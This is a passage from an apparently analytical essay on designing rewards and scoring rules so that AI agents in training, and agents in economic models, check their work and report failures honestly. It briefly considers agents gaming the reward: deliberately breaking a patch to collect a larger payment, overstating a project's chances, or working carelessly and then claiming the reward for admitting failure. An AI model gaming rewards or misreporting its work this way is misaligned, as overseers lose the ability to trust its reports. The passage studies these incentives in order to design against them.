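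This is consistent with *SocialRL* (2026), which proves that, for a single task, GRPO with large groups moves the model in the same direction as plain expected reward. Here each patch is a separate task. The division multiplies the differences by 40 when the patch works and by about 2 when it fails, and larger groups would not correct this imbalance.

The table's figures are calculated rather than measured in training, but several papers have found the same mechanism. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in a group of two, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trained models to recommend items, with a reward equal to the share of people who had named the item. When only one attempt in a group hit an item, it received the same advantage whether one person in 40 had named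 the item or all 40 had. Training with this reward broke down on one model but went well on another once the researchers had controlled for length, so they treat the problem as a worst case.

One remedy is to leave the division out, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does. The attempts that checked then come out ahead by the right amount, as the last column of the table shows. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* also tried dividing by a figure computed over the whole batch of tasks. This avoids inflating the small differences, but dividing group by group worked better on the paper's smaller model.

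The practical effect of the division seems to depend on the reward. With rewards of only 0 and 1, Bay and Yearick show that it changes how much weight each task gets. A task the model solves 5 or 95 per cent of the time gets more than twice the weight of one it solves half the time. This affects which tasks improve first, but on any single task the model still does best by succeeding more often. In a small comparison on school mathematics, *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured 52.6 per cent accuracy for the standard method and 52.9 and 54.4 per cent in two runs of Dr. GRPO, gains about as large as the variation between runs. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) likewise found little effect on mathematics with 0/1 rewards, but better results without the division when rewards were finely graded and noisy. *Plan-R1* (2025),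 which trains models to plan safe routes, warns that the division can distort rewards whose sizes express priorities. A scoring rule that deducts points for checking produces finely graded rewards whose sizes express priorities, so a designer who uses one should probably drop the division.

### Where an AI agent's cost comes from

A check has a drawback for a model in training only if the designer deducts reward for it, if a limit means it leaves less room for other work, or if long behaviour is harder to learn.

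Some penalties target checking directly. Chang and colleagues studied reasoning models that kept re-verifying an answer after first reaching it. Nearly 45 per cent of the reasoning came after that point, and on one set of mathematics problems the final answer matched the first one 96 per cent of the time. They therefore penalized only the text after the first stable answer. Their two trained models wrote less than half as much as before, and accuracy rose. These checks had almost no gain, in the sense used earlier, because they hardly ever changed the model's belief, so it is right to penalize them. The result may not extend to checks that bring in new information, such as running a test. Chang and colleagues say that verification can help, particularly when it examines intermediate steps.

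Under group scoring, the same penalty matters more as the model improves. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) points out that when 15 of 16 attempts are correct, a correct answer that is longer than average may get a negative advantage. Suppose the reward is pass/fail with a penalty of 0.05 for running the check, and only one attempt in a group of sixteen ran it and produced a working patch. That attempt scores above the group's average if one of the other fifteen failed, but below it if none did, in which case the update discourages checking.

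A limit on response length can make checking reduce an agent's expected reward even when the designer deducts nothing for extra tokens. Chang and colleagues allowed a 1.5-billion-parameter model 8,192 tokens per problem. Of the responses that ran out of room, 23 per cent already contained the correct answer, and the model had spent most of its reasoning in those cases rechecking it, but they were all graded as failures. If a check has a one in twenty chance of using up the space needed for a correct answer worth 1, it reduces the reward by 0.05 on average. Multiplying the rewards won't make such a check worthwhile, even without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because the expected loss grows by the same factor as the gain.

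Long behaviour can also be hard to learn. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so the tokens in a decisive check get no more credit than the rest. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, says that the usual way of averaging over tokens dilutes the penalty for a long wrong answer. It should also dilute the credit for a long correct answer, which would work against careful attempts that succeed. And if the model runs a check in only one attempt in a hundred, 92 per cent of groups of eight attempts will contain no check to reinforce, however large the gain from checking.

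### When the money is real

The employer's limits also apply when an AI agent works for pay. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study a customer who hands tasks to an AI service and sees only the quality of the results. The service secretly chooses which language model to use and how many tokens to use. A service paid by the token gains by being long-winded, so Sreenivas and Larson instead give it a share α of the value of the results.

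In their model, accuracy increases with the number of tokens x, but at a diminishing rate:

accuracy = M × (1 − e^(−kx))

Here M is the highest accuracy that the model can reach and k is how fast it gets there. If a token costs c, the service uses no tokens until its share α exceeds τ = c/(Mk). Above that, it uses (1/k) × ln(α/τ) tokens. With a single model available, the customer's best offer is a share of √τ. With two models, the service uses the cheaper one until its share reaches a threshold and then switches to the better one, so the customer may have to offer more than √τ to get the better model.

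Sreenivas and Larson fitted these curves to small open models on mathematics problems and general exam questions, adding an initial stretch of tokens that produces no correct answers. On mathematics, the highest accuracy is 50 per cent for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 82 per cent for one with 3 billion, and the threshold share is about 0.37. Suppose each percentage point of accuracy is worth 1 to the customer. With Sreenivas and Larson's fitted values and assumed token prices, she can offer a share of 0.14, get the small model and keep about 37, or offer 0.37, get the larger model at about 70 per cent accuracy and keep about 45. At the higher share, the service spends about 590 tokens per question, although about 800 would be best for the two parties together.

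The customer could do better still by letting the service keep the full value of its results and charging it a fixed fee. The service would then spend the 800 tokens, and she could collect a fee of about 62. But if the results were poor, the service would have to pay the fee from its own funds. Sreenivas and Larson show that if limited liability prevents this, the best contract is again the simple share. Raising the share increases effort here because the price of tokens doesn't rise with it, but the customer pays for every increase.

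They also let a simple learning algorithm play the service, choosing models and token budgets by trial and error. Its switching points were mostly within 10 to 15 per cent of the predicted ones. The test is somewhat favourable to the theory, since they built the shape of the predicted payoffs into the algorithm and chose most of the token prices so that a switch would occur. They also gave the role to three large language models, told them to maximise profit and showed them a record of the last 20 rounds. The language models usually switched to the better model as the share increased, but all three used fewer tokens than would have been most profitable.

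## Which scoring rules give the strongest reason to check

Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't lead to more checking, so a designer who wants more has to change the shape of the scoring rule. Li and colleagues look for the proper scoring rule with the largest gain from checking, among rules that keep every score between 0 and 1. Without limits on the scores, no rule would be best, because doubling the scores would double the gain.

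The question came out of teaching, where students who grade each other's homework can skip the reading and predict the class average. If 80 per cent of submissions meet a criterion, a student who predicts 0.8 every time earns 0.84 on average under the quadratic rule. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022) reports that the quadratic rule failed in practice to make students put in enough effort.

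A reward designer may also want a fixed range because the score for a report is often only one part of the reward, and if it grew too large it would outweigh the other parts, such as marks for solving the task. In the patch example, the check's cost of 0.05 is then a twentieth of the range.

### A V with its tip at the prior

Li and colleagues show that the best curve V (the highest score the agent can expect at each belief) is made of two straight lines that meet at the prior.

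This is because any convex curve that satisfies the limits can be replaced by two straight lines joining its point at the prior to its two ends. The original curve lies on or below these lines. The new curve is therefore at least as high at every posterior and equally high at the prior, so the gain cannot fall. The new curve also satisfies the limits, which restrict the gap between the best and worst scores within each state. Straightening the curve makes it less steep at its ends, which narrows that gap.

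The gain under such a rule is the difference between the slopes of the two lines, multiplied by the average amount by which the posterior q exceeds the prior p (counting a fall as zero). The limits on the scores allow a difference in slopes of at most 1 / max(p, 1 − p), so

largest possible gain = average of max(q − p, 0) / max(p, 1 − p)

The cap on the slopes depends only on the prior. A better check produces a larger gain, but the same rule is best for good and poor checks. The designer can therefore choose the rule's shape without knowing how informative the check is or how much effort it takes.

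With a prior of 0.7, the best rule asks for a verdict. It pays 3/7 for a correct "works", 1 for a correct "fails" and nothing for a wrong verdict. An agent that knows only the prior expects 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3 from saying "works" and 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 from saying "fails". It is indifferent, so any evidence at all will tip it one way or the other. The firm in the previous section paid its tester by the same rule at one sixth of the size. (An agent that writes the patch itself might break it to collect the larger payment, which a later section takes up.)

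### A noisy check

If the check is perfect, the V-shaped rule and the simpler rule that pays 1 for any correct verdict both have a gain of 0.3. Their gains differ when the check is unreliable. Suppose the agent's test passes 69 per cent of working patches but also 40 per cent of faulty ones. A pass then raises the agent's belief from 0.7 to 0.8, and a failure lowers it to 0.55.

| Reward rule | Expected reward without the check | After a pass (probability 0.6) | After a failure (probability 0.4) | Average with the check | Gain |
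|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a correct verdict | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Quadratic | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.753 | 0.805 | 0.015 |
| V-shaped | 0.30 | 0.343 | 0.45 | 0.386 | 0.086 |

Only the V-shaped rule rewards the agent enough to cover the 0.05 cost of running the test. An agent that earns 1 for any correct verdict gains nothing from the test, because even after a failure the patch is more likely to work than not, so it says "works" either way. The quadratic rule rewards the small change in belief, but its curve bends too gently between beliefs of 0.55 and 0.8 for the reward to cover the cost. Under the V-shaped rule, an agent that sees the test fail says "fails", because it expects 0.45 from that verdict and 0.24 from "works".

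After subtracting its cost, checking has an advantage of about 0.036. That is enough reason to check for an agent that calculates the advantage, but a model in training has to detect it in rewards that vary much more, with a standard deviation of about 0.35 among attempts that check. It would take more than a hundred attempts with checking, and as many without, for the difference between their average rewards to exceed its standard error.

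### How far off the prior can be

The sharp tip makes the rule sensitive to mistakes about the prior. If the designer thinks 65 per cent of patches work when 70 per cent do, she will put the tip at 0.65, and the gain from the noisy check will fall from 0.086 to 0.062. If she puts the tip at 0.6, the gain falls to 0.033, and the agent stops checking. Overestimating the share of patches that work does more harm here. A tip at 0.75 reduces the gain to 0.04, and a tip at 0.8 reduces it to zero, because the posterior never rises above 0.8.

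Li and colleagues prove that the loss is at most three times the error, and that a modest sample is enough to estimate the prior. A designer with hidden tests can count how many patches pass. After 2,000 patches, her estimate of an overall pass rate of 0.7 will have a standard error of about 0.01.

But the tip has to be at the agent's prior for the particular patch, and tasks can differ widely from the overall rate. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a prior of 0.95, and half are hard, with a prior of 0.45, so the overall rate is 0.7. On an easy task, a check that moves the belief to 0.9 or 1 never crosses a tip at 0.7, so the agent gains nothing from checking. The designer could set the tip for each task from the share of successful attempts in its group, but with sixteen attempts the standard error is about 0.11, as large as the errors that removed the gain above. Pooling tasks of similar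 difficulty would work better.

If the principal knows nothing about the prior, the quadratic rule is a reasonable fallback. Li and colleagues show that it gains at least g² when a V-shaped rule with the right tip would gain g. This guarantee is weak (0.01 when the best rule would gain 0.1), but no single rule chosen without knowing the prior can guarantee more than 32 times as much.

### Reports with many claims

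An AI agent that writes a research report makes many claims at once. Li and colleagues show that the agent can have very little reason to check them if it is graded in the obvious way, by scoring each claim and taking the average, which keeps the total between 0 and 1.

In their example, one round of effort covers all n claims and settles each with probability 1/n. If each claim is as likely to be right as wrong, settling it raises its expected score from 1/2 to 1, but it counts for only 1/n of the total. The expected gain from one round is therefore n × (1/n) × (1/n) × 1/2, or 1/(2n), which is 0.025 for a report with 20 claims and 0.005 for one with 100.

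The alternative is to let the agent choose which claim the grader will score. An agent that has settled at least one claim will choose a settled one and earn 1, while an agent that has settled none will earn one half on average. The chance of settling at least one is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which never falls below 0.63, so the gain stays near 0.32 however long the report is. Li and colleagues prove that a rule of this kind always achieves at least an eighth of the best possible gain, and that the designer can write it knowing only the prior for each claim.

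Most claims in a report are more likely to be right than wrong, and the rule adjusts its scores for that. If nine claims in ten are right, an agent scores 1 for correctly calling a claim false, 0.56 for correctly calling one true, 0.44 for wrongly calling one false, and 0 for wrongly calling one true. An agent that knows only the prior expects to score 0.5 whichever claim it picks and whatever it says about it. If it read carefully enough to settle all 20 claims, it would find at least one error 88 per cent of the time, and its expected score would rise by about 0.45. Under an average of the best separate rules, the same reading would raise its expected score by 0.1.

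The grader also has to verify only one claim. A random spot check saves the same labour, but as Li and colleagues note, it amounts to averaging, since each claim has a 1/n chance of counting. However, if the agent chooses the claim and the designer uses one prior for every claim, the agent can pick something trivially true and collect the 0.56 without checking anything. That does little harm here, because vouching for a true claim scores barely more than ignorance does.

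A bigger problem arises when each claim needs its own check, because an agent that has found one false claim has nothing more to gain and stops. If there are 20 claims and each has a one in ten chance of being false, an agent checking them in order would stop after about nine checks on average.

### Rules for separate checks

Hartline and colleagues study this second case, in which the agent decides claim by claim whether to check. They assume that each claim is equally likely to be true or false, and that a check either settles the claim or shows nothing. If a single check takes effort c and succeeds with probability s, the score range must be at least 2c/s to make the check worthwhile, because success raises the expected score by only half the range.

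The threshold rule, one of two rules proposed for grading many claims, sets a number of findings that the agent must report. The agent scores 1 if it reaches that number without making a false statement, and 0 otherwise. An agent with too few findings can guess the rest, but each guess halves its chance of scoring 1.

Suppose a report has 20 claims, and each check always settles a claim but takes effort worth 0.04 on the scoring scale. Under averaging, a check raises the expected score by only 0.025, so the agent checks nothing. Under a threshold of 20, an agent that checks everything scores 1 and uses 0.8 in effort, which leaves 0.2. If it skips one check, it has to guess that claim, so it expects a score of 0.5 after using 0.76 in effort, a net loss of 0.26. If it guesses every claim, its chance of success is about one in a million. Checking everything is therefore its best plan, even though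 the effort uses up four fifths of the range of scores.

A low threshold suits checks that seldom find anything. Suppose each of the 20 checks has a one in twenty chance of settling its claim, and one finding is enough for full marks. An agent that plans to run all of them then has an expected gain of 0.0094 from each, compared with 0.00125 under averaging. An agent that can stop early will stop after its first finding.

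The other rule adds up separate scores with high stakes, subtracts a constant, and limits the total to between 0 and 1. It works well when checks usually succeed, because the total is then predictable and the limits seldom matter. Under such a rule, the agent could give a verdict on each of the 20 claims and receive 0.1 for every correct one beyond the tenth. If each check takes effort worth 0.04, an agent that checks every claim nets 0.2, compared with an average of about 0.09 for one that guesses every verdict.

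Hartline and colleagues prove that the better of their two rules always achieves at least 1/1091 of the best possible result. The theorem is useful for choosing which shapes of rule to try, but the bound is too small to indicate much about how well they will perform. Finding the exact optimum is computationally intractable in general.

For a model in training, the rule with cut-offs has an advantage that the theory leaves out. It rewards the model for checking some claims long before it has learned to check them all. A calculating agent can see that 20 checks are worthwhile even though the first ten earn it nothing, but a model has to find the right behaviour by trial and error. If it checks ten claims and guesses the rest, the threshold of 20 gives it full marks about once in a thousand attempts, whereas the rule with cut-offs gives it 0.5 on average. Either rule would need adjusting for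 a real report, because most claims in a real report are true and an agent that vouched for all of them would score well.

### When the designer does not know what checking costs

The V-shaped rule provides the largest gain from checking, but the designer can't be sure that the gain outweighs the effort unless she knows how much effort the check takes and how informative it is. Economists have proposed several ways to manage without that knowledge.

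Osband's forecaster can make his estimate more precise at a constant cost per unit of precision, where precision is one divided by the variance of his error. According to *Incentivizing Information Acquisition* (Wu, 2026), the best contract charges him for the squared error of his report and adds a term that is linear in the error of his initial belief. The charge for squared error leads each forecaster to choose his precision based on his own costs. If the contract deducts β times the squared error and precision costs him k per unit, he will choose a precision of √(β/k), so a forecaster with four times the costs will be half as precise. The conclusion that this contract is best assumes that the principal's own losses also grow with the squared error and that she weighs them against what she pays.

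Another approach is to choose the contract with the best worst case. Carroll's *Robust Incentives for Effort* considers a principal who knows of one action the agent can take, which produces 90 on average and costs him 10, but suspects that he has others. Suppose she gives him a third of the output. The known action is worth 30 − 10 = 20 to him, so he will choose another only if it is worth at least 20 too. His average pay is therefore at least 20 whatever he does, and since she keeps twice what he gets, she is sure of at least 40 on average. No other kind of contract guarantees her more.

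A principal can pay an expert who gathers information a share of the value of the decision that his report supports. Carroll (2019), in *Robust incentives for information acquisition*, finds that a variant of this, the restricted-investment contract, gives the principal the highest guaranteed payoff. The expert picks from a limited list of the principal's possible decisions, and she pays him in proportion to what his pick would have earned in the true state. She can still make a different decision herself. Carroll assumes that neither side minds risk, that pay cannot be negative, and that the principal knows at least some of the research the expert could do.

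The investor limits the list of choices to save money. In the first section's example, she can buy a safe asset worth 5 or a risky one worth 10 if its price rises (one time in three) and 0 if it falls. Suppose she can also make a bet that pays 6 if the price falls and nothing if it rises. With all three choices on the list, at least one earns nothing whether the price rises or falls, so she cannot deduct anything from the expert's pay without risking a negative payment. If she removes the bet, every remaining choice earns at least 5 when the price rises, and she can deduct his share of that 5. Getting him to do perfect research at a cost of 0.5 then requires her to pay 1.50 on average instead of 1.57.

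Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) minimize regret instead of optimizing for the worst case. Regret is the gap between what the principal gets and what she could have got had she known everything. *Learning to Incentivize Information Acquisition* describes their setting as having several agents, a single round and a principal who does not know what information each agent can obtain. Oesterheld and Conitzer also conclude that she should pay in shares. Suppose there is one expert, his research is worth v to her, and she gives him a share s. If the research costs him almost nothing, she has given away nearly sv needlessly. If it costs him slightly more than sv, he won't do it, and she loses nearly (1 − s)v. The larger of the two regrets is smallest when s is one half.

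A reward designer has little reason to use half shares or limited lists, because she loses nothing by rewarding the agent generously. Her only concern is that the agent might skip checks it should run, so she can set the reward equal to the full value of the decision, as Fang and colleagues suggest. For example, suppose accepting a patch is worth 1 to her if it works and −3 if it is faulty. She should accept a patch only if the probability that it works is above 0.75. Suppose also that the agent's reward equals the value of its recommendation to her. Without the noisy check, the agent recommends rejection and earns 0. The check leads it to recommend acceptance six times in ten, with an expected reward of 0.2 each time, so running the check raises its expected reward by 0.12.

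If the designer has to fit this reward into a range of 1, it becomes a V-shaped rule that gives 1/3 for a correct "works" and 1 for a correct "fails". The tip of the V is at 0.75, where her decision changes, rather than at the prior. The gain is 0.04, which doesn't cover a charge of 0.05. A designer who rewards the agent according to her own values therefore gives it less incentive to check, but the agent checks most readily where a finding would change her decision.

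### Checks that come in small steps

A V-shaped rule is a poor choice when the agent learns gradually. A small step that doesn't move the agent's belief past the tip of the V adds nothing to its expected score, so the agent may stop checking far too soon. Chen and Yu look for rules that do well in the worst case over many possible checks, including an endless series of small ones.

They also limit rewards differently. They require an honest agent's expected reward to lie between 0 and 1 at every belief, but individual scores can fall outside that range. For a single known check, the best rule is again V-shaped. In the patch example, it is the earlier rule multiplied by ten thirds, apart from a term that depends only on the state, and it deducts 2.33 for a wrong "works". Its gain is 0.286 instead of 0.086, an increase that comes entirely from the looser limits.

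For small steps, the gain is about half the curvature of V at the current belief times the variance of the step. If the designer knows only that each step has some minimum variance, whatever the current belief, she wants the lowest curvature to be as high as possible. The quadratic rule achieves this because its curvature is the same at every belief.

The logarithmic rule is best when the agent learns by repeated sampling, for example by running an unreliable test repeatedly to predict whether its next run will pass. When the estimate is near 0 or 1, another run hardly moves it, so the curve has to bend more sharply there. If both rules are scaled so that V runs from 0 to 1, then after samples worth m observations, one more run raises the expected score by roughly 0.72/(m + 1)² under the logarithmic rule, whatever the estimate. Under the quadratic rule, the gain is roughly 1/(m + 1)² at an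 estimate of 0.5 but only 0.08/(m + 1)² at 0.98. Chen and Yu prove these results for smooth curves, in the limit of many samples. The logarithmic rule's penalty for a confident mistake has no limit, so a designer using it in training would have to cap the penalty or keep reports away from 0 and 1.

### Learning the rule by trial

A principal who meets the same agent many times can find a good scoring rule by experiment. *Learning to Incentivize Information Acquisition* gives an algorithm for doing this when the agent can choose among several levels of effort and the principal does not know the cost of each. In each round she announces a rule, the agent responds, and she updates her estimates.

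The designer can infer the agent's cost of checking from the point where it changes its behaviour. Suppose the patch agent skips its perfect check when she multiplies the quadratic rule by 0.2 and runs it when she multiplies by 0.3. She can keep halving the interval until she finds the switch at about 0.24, where the agent's gain from checking equals its cost. The algorithm combines searches like this with estimates of how informative each level of effort is. It then picks the rule that looks most profitable on an optimistic reading of the evidence, and mixes in a little of a rule already known to produce the intended level of effort.

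The total shortfall compared with the best rule grows with the number of rounds T at a rate of T^(2/3), so the average shortfall per round shrinks. With a thousand times as many rounds, the average falls to about a tenth. This guarantee assumes that the principal sees which level of effort the agent chose and starts with a set of rules that between them bring out every level. Without those starting rules, no algorithm can guarantee that the total shortfall grows more slowly than T, because the rules that produce the desired effort may be such a small share of the possible rules that she never tries one.

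A reward designer can meet the first assumption for tool calls, which she can log, but not for careful rereading. She can meet the second if she can start from shares of her own valuation and increase them step by step, which works when extra effort brings diminishing returns. The assumption that the agent immediately chooses its best response to each new rule is harder to meet. A model adapts over many updates, so one round of this algorithm corresponds to a training run, or a long stretch of one, and ten thousand episodes may amount to only a few rounds.

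If she can run thousands of episodes, she would usually do better to use some of them for measurement. She controls the tools, so she can run the check on 2,000 patches herself and compare the results with the hidden tests to learn how many patches work and how far a result should move the agent's belief. She also sets the charge for the check, so she has every number in the noisy-check calculation and can work out in advance whether a V-shaped rule will reward the agent enough to offset the charge. She therefore has little need for the worst-case contracts. The quadratic and logarithmic rules remain useful where checks come in many small steps or the prior varies from task to task. Trial and error across training runs is worthwhile mainly for checks she can't run herself, and for finding out whether the model's belief moves as far as the evidence warrants.

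### Estimates instead of verdicts

Some reports give a number, such as how many seconds a program will take to run, and the agent can choose how precisely to measure it. Wu studies a principal with a fixed budget who has no use for leftover money and wants only to make the estimate as precise as possible. The best rule is often to pay the whole budget if the report is within some distance d of the truth, and nothing otherwise.

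In Wu's model, the agent sees the true value plus an error. He chooses the precision λ, which is one divided by the scale of the error, and higher precision costs him more. Before he investigates, every value is equally likely. The elasticity of the error density is the percentage by which the density falls when the error grows by one per cent. The cutoff rule is optimal for every possible cost function exactly when this elasticity, wherever it is above 1, never decreases as errors get larger. The normal, Laplace, logistic and uniform distributions all meet this condition.

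An elasticity of 1 separates errors that become more likely as precision rises from errors that become less likely. Paying in full for errors that become more likely always encourages precision. Among errors that become less likely, a rising elasticity means that smaller errors are stronger evidence of precision, so it is best to move any reward for a large error to a smaller one. The resulting rule pays the full prize if the report falls within a single interval around the truth, and nothing otherwise. An honest report gives the agent his best chance of winning the prize, and his attitude to risk makes no difference because he gets either all of it or nothing.

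The right cutoff, unlike the tip of the V-shaped rule, depends on the cost of precision. Suppose the agent's error in seconds is normally distributed with standard deviation 1/λ, the prize is 1, and the agent pays 0.5 × λ.

| Cutoff (seconds) | Standard deviation the agent chooses (seconds) |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | none: he makes no effort |
| 0.8 | 1.14 |
| 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 1.31 |

If the cutoff is too tight, the agent has so little chance of winning that effort isn't worthwhile, and if it is too loose, he can win with a careless estimate. When errors are normally distributed and the agent is willing to take the job at the best cutoff, that cutoff equals one standard deviation of the error he makes under it, so he wins about 68 per cent of the time. If he isn't willing, the principal has to widen the cutoff until he is.

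In training, a tight cutoff has the same drawback as a high threshold. If a model's early estimates are off by ten seconds, a cutoff of one second will give nearly every attempt a reward of 0, leaving almost no signal for improving the estimates. A designer could start with a cutoff of ten seconds and narrow it as the errors shrink, stopping when further narrowing makes the estimates worse.

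## Rewarding the admission of failure

A scoring rule rewards an agent for a report about a fact the agent did not influence. But an agent that discovers a failure often helped cause it, and a reward for admitting failures may make it less careful to avoid them. *Is no news bad news?* (Levitt and Snyder, 1997) studies how a firm can get both hard work and early warning from the same employee.

### Early warning in a firm

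In their model, a firm announces a wage scheme, and a manager decides whether to work hard on a project. The firm cannot see his effort. The manager then privately learns x, the project's chance of success, which tends to be higher if he worked hard. He reports x, and the firm either cancels the project or lets it finish. A finished project makes money if it succeeds and loses money if it fails, while a cancelled one does neither. The manager does not mind risk, but his wage cannot fall below a minimum.

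Suppose first that the firm cannot cancel. Its best contract pays the manager the floor for a failure and a bonus for a success, whatever he reports. He then has no reason to lie about x, so the firm gets an honest report without paying more than it already pays for effort. It can use the report for any decision that still lets it see whether the project succeeds. For example, it could license another company's technology as a fallback. If the licence costs I and is worth R only if the firm's own project fails, the firm should buy it when (1 − x) × R is greater than I.

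Cancellation is different, because nobody finds out whether a cancelled project would have succeeded. Under the same contract, a manager who admits that x is low loses his chance of the bonus, so he will overstate x. To prevent this, the firm has to pay him something when it cancels. If the bonus for success is w and the firm cancels whenever x is below a cutoff z, it should pay him z × w for a warning. He expects x × w if the project continues, so he prefers the warning payment exactly when x is below z. This payment is less than the bonus for success, but more than he would get for keeping quiet and failing.

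The warning payment weakens his reason to work, since a careless manager is more likely to have a hopeless project and collect it. The firm has to raise the bonus for success to compensate, and the warning payment rises with it. If hard work costs him an extra k, Levitt and Snyder's formula for the bonus is

w = k / (average of max(x, z) after hard work − average of max(x, z) after careless work)

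Suppose that careless work makes every value of x between 0 and 1 equally likely, and that hard work costs an extra 1 and gives the manager the better of two such draws. The firm gains 60 from a success and loses 60 from a failure, and the wage floor is 0.

| The firm cancels | Bonus for success | Payment for a warning | Manager's average pay | Firm's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 6 | none | 4 | 16 |
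| When x is below 0.36 | 8.5 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 18.2 |
| When x is below 0.5 | 12 | 6 | 8.5 | 16.5 |

The firm expects to lose money on any project with x below 0.5, yet it does best to let those between 0.36 and 0.5 run. Levitt and Snyder prove that a firm that wants hard work should always tolerate some losing projects. Letting a few randomly chosen hopeless projects finish would also help, and a later section covers random audits. A firm that cannot commit to letting losing projects run will cancel every project it expects to lose money on, and the manager will know this. In the example, such a firm makes 16.5, barely more than it would make without asking for warnings. With some other numbers, it would make more by not asking.

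The firm can also let the manager decide. With the same three wages, he will cancel the project whenever x is below z. A coding agent that can either submit its patch or admit that the patch doesn't work is in much the same position.

### A free signal and a costly check

In Levitt and Snyder's model, the manager learns x without effort. Their result about costless truth therefore applies only to getting him to reveal x, not to getting him to find it out.

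If the manager had to investigate to learn x, the contract without cancellation would give him no reason to do so, because his expected pay would be a straight line in x, as under the pass/fail reward. With cancellation, his expected pay is w × max(x, z), which has a corner at z. In the example, a manager who has worked hard would gain 0.13 on average from learning x if the cutoff is 0.36, and 0.5 if it is 0.5. The warning payment is purely an expense in Levitt and Snyder's model, but here it would make investigating worth the effort.

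### Bets and projects

The experts that Zermeño Vallés studies must work to get information. In his basketball example, everyone sees who won, regardless of how the gambler bet. In his other example, the expert advises on a project whose result becomes known only if somebody undertakes it.

When the result is always visible, a menu of pay schemes lets the expert's pay depend on a different question from the one the client has to decide. In the previous section's example, the designer should accept a patch only if it is more than 75 per cent likely to work, but the reward that gives the agent the strongest reason to check has its tip at the prior of 70 per cent. An agent that thinks the patch is 72 per cent likely to work should therefore recommend rejecting it while betting that it works. With a single pay scheme, every recommendation to reject would carry the same bet, so the designer would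 have to either accept some patches she should reject or give the agent less reason to check. Zermeño Vallés finds that the best menu for the basketball expert typically includes an option in which the gambler backs one team and the expert gets paid only if the other wins.

When the client rejects a project, there is no result on which to base the expert's pay. An expert who is sure that a project will fail must therefore get the same pay as one who merely thinks it unlikely to succeed. On a graph of his expected pay against his belief that the project will succeed, the curve must be flat, and at its lowest, over all the beliefs at which he recommends rejection. A long flat stretch limits how much the curve can bend, and so how much the expert can gain from investigating. To keep him investigating, the client can shorten the flat stretch by undertaking some projects that look likely to fail.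 Zermeño Vallés shows that the client may therefore want to undertake projects too often, but never too rarely. Levitt and Snyder's firm also tolerates some losing projects, but it does so to keep the manager working hard.

### A price for admitting a broken patch

If the designer discards a patch untested whenever the agent admits that it is broken, an admission is like a cancelled project. Suppose the reward is 1 for submitting a working patch, 0 for submitting a broken one, and b for admitting failure. An agent that believes its patch works with probability q expects q if it submits and b if it admits failure, so V(q) = max(q, b). The agent submits whenever q is greater than b, so b is also its confidence threshold.

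With a prior of 0.7 and a perfect check that costs 0.05, checking leaves the agent with 0.7 + 0.3b − 0.05. If b is at most 0.7, its best alternative is to submit without checking and expect 0.7. Checking is then worthwhile if 0.3b is at least 0.05, or b is at least 1/6. (This is the same calculation as for repairs, because an admission reward of b is worth as much to the agent as the ability to repair a fraction b of the faults it finds.)

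If b is above 0.7, the agent's best alternative to checking is to admit failure without looking and collect b for certain. Checking beats this if 0.7 × (1 − b) is at least 0.05, so b can be at most about 0.93. The agent therefore checks if b is between 1/6 and 0.93, and its gain from checking is largest, at 0.21, when b equals the prior of 0.7.

A less reliable test leaves much less room for error in setting b. The noisy test in the previous section moves the agent's belief to 0.8 if the patch passes and 0.55 if it fails. If that test costs 0.05, it is worthwhile only when b is between 0.675 and about 0.717. The agent submits without testing if b is lower, and gives up without testing if b is higher.

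### Careful work

Suppose the agent also decides how carefully to write the patch. Careful work costs 0.2 and produces a patch that works with probability 0.7. Careless work costs nothing, but the patch works with probability 0.4. If a perfect check is available in both cases, the agent's expected reward, minus its costs, is as follows.

| b | Careful, then check | Careful, submit unchecked | Careless, then check | Careless, submit unchecked | Admit at once |
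|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.48 | **0.50** | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | **0.525** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 | **0.65** | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.735 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.40 | **0.95** |

At b = 0.5, the agent is perfectly honest and checks everything, but it no longer tries hard to write a good patch. Careful work raises the chance of a working patch by 0.3, and a working patch earns 1 − b more than an honest admission. Careful work is therefore worth its cost only if 0.3 × (1 − b) is at least 0.2, so b can be at most 1/3. Together with the checking condition, this leaves a range from 1/6 to 1/3. If careful work cost more than 0.25, no value of b would get the agent both to work carefully and to check. (An agent might also break its patch deliberately, which the next section considers.)

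### Running the tests anyway

A firm that cancels a project never learns how it would have turned out, but a designer can usually run her hidden tests on a patch that the agent has given up on. She can then give the reward b only if the patch is broken. An agent that thinks the patch has a 0.7 chance of working therefore expects 0.3b instead of b from admitting failure without checking, so the upper limit of 0.93 no longer applies.

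The limit of 1/3 remains, because a careless agent can still collect b by checking its patch, finding a fault and admitting the fault, which the tests then confirm. The tests can detect a false admission, but they don't show whether a true one followed careless work or careful work and bad luck.

The designer can remove the limit of 1/3 by also raising the reward for success. If an honest failure earns b and a working submission earns 1 + b, an honest success always earns 1 more than an honest failure. Careful work is then worth 0.3 to the agent, which covers its cost of 0.2. Levitt and Snyder's firm did something similar when it raised the bonus for success from 6 to 8.5. Its average wage bill went up by nearly half, whereas the designer only needs a wider range of rewards. If the top reward has to stay at 1, she must scale all the rewards down while the costs of careful work and checking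 stay the same, and the limit comes back.

### Leaving admissions out of the reward

Since the hidden tests can always show whether the patch works, Levitt and Snyder's first result suggests an even simpler reward. The designer could reward working patches and ignore the report. The agent would then have no reason to lie, and economists assume that an indifferent agent does what the principal wants, so it should report honestly what it already knows. However, this reward would not compensate the agent for the effort of checking further.

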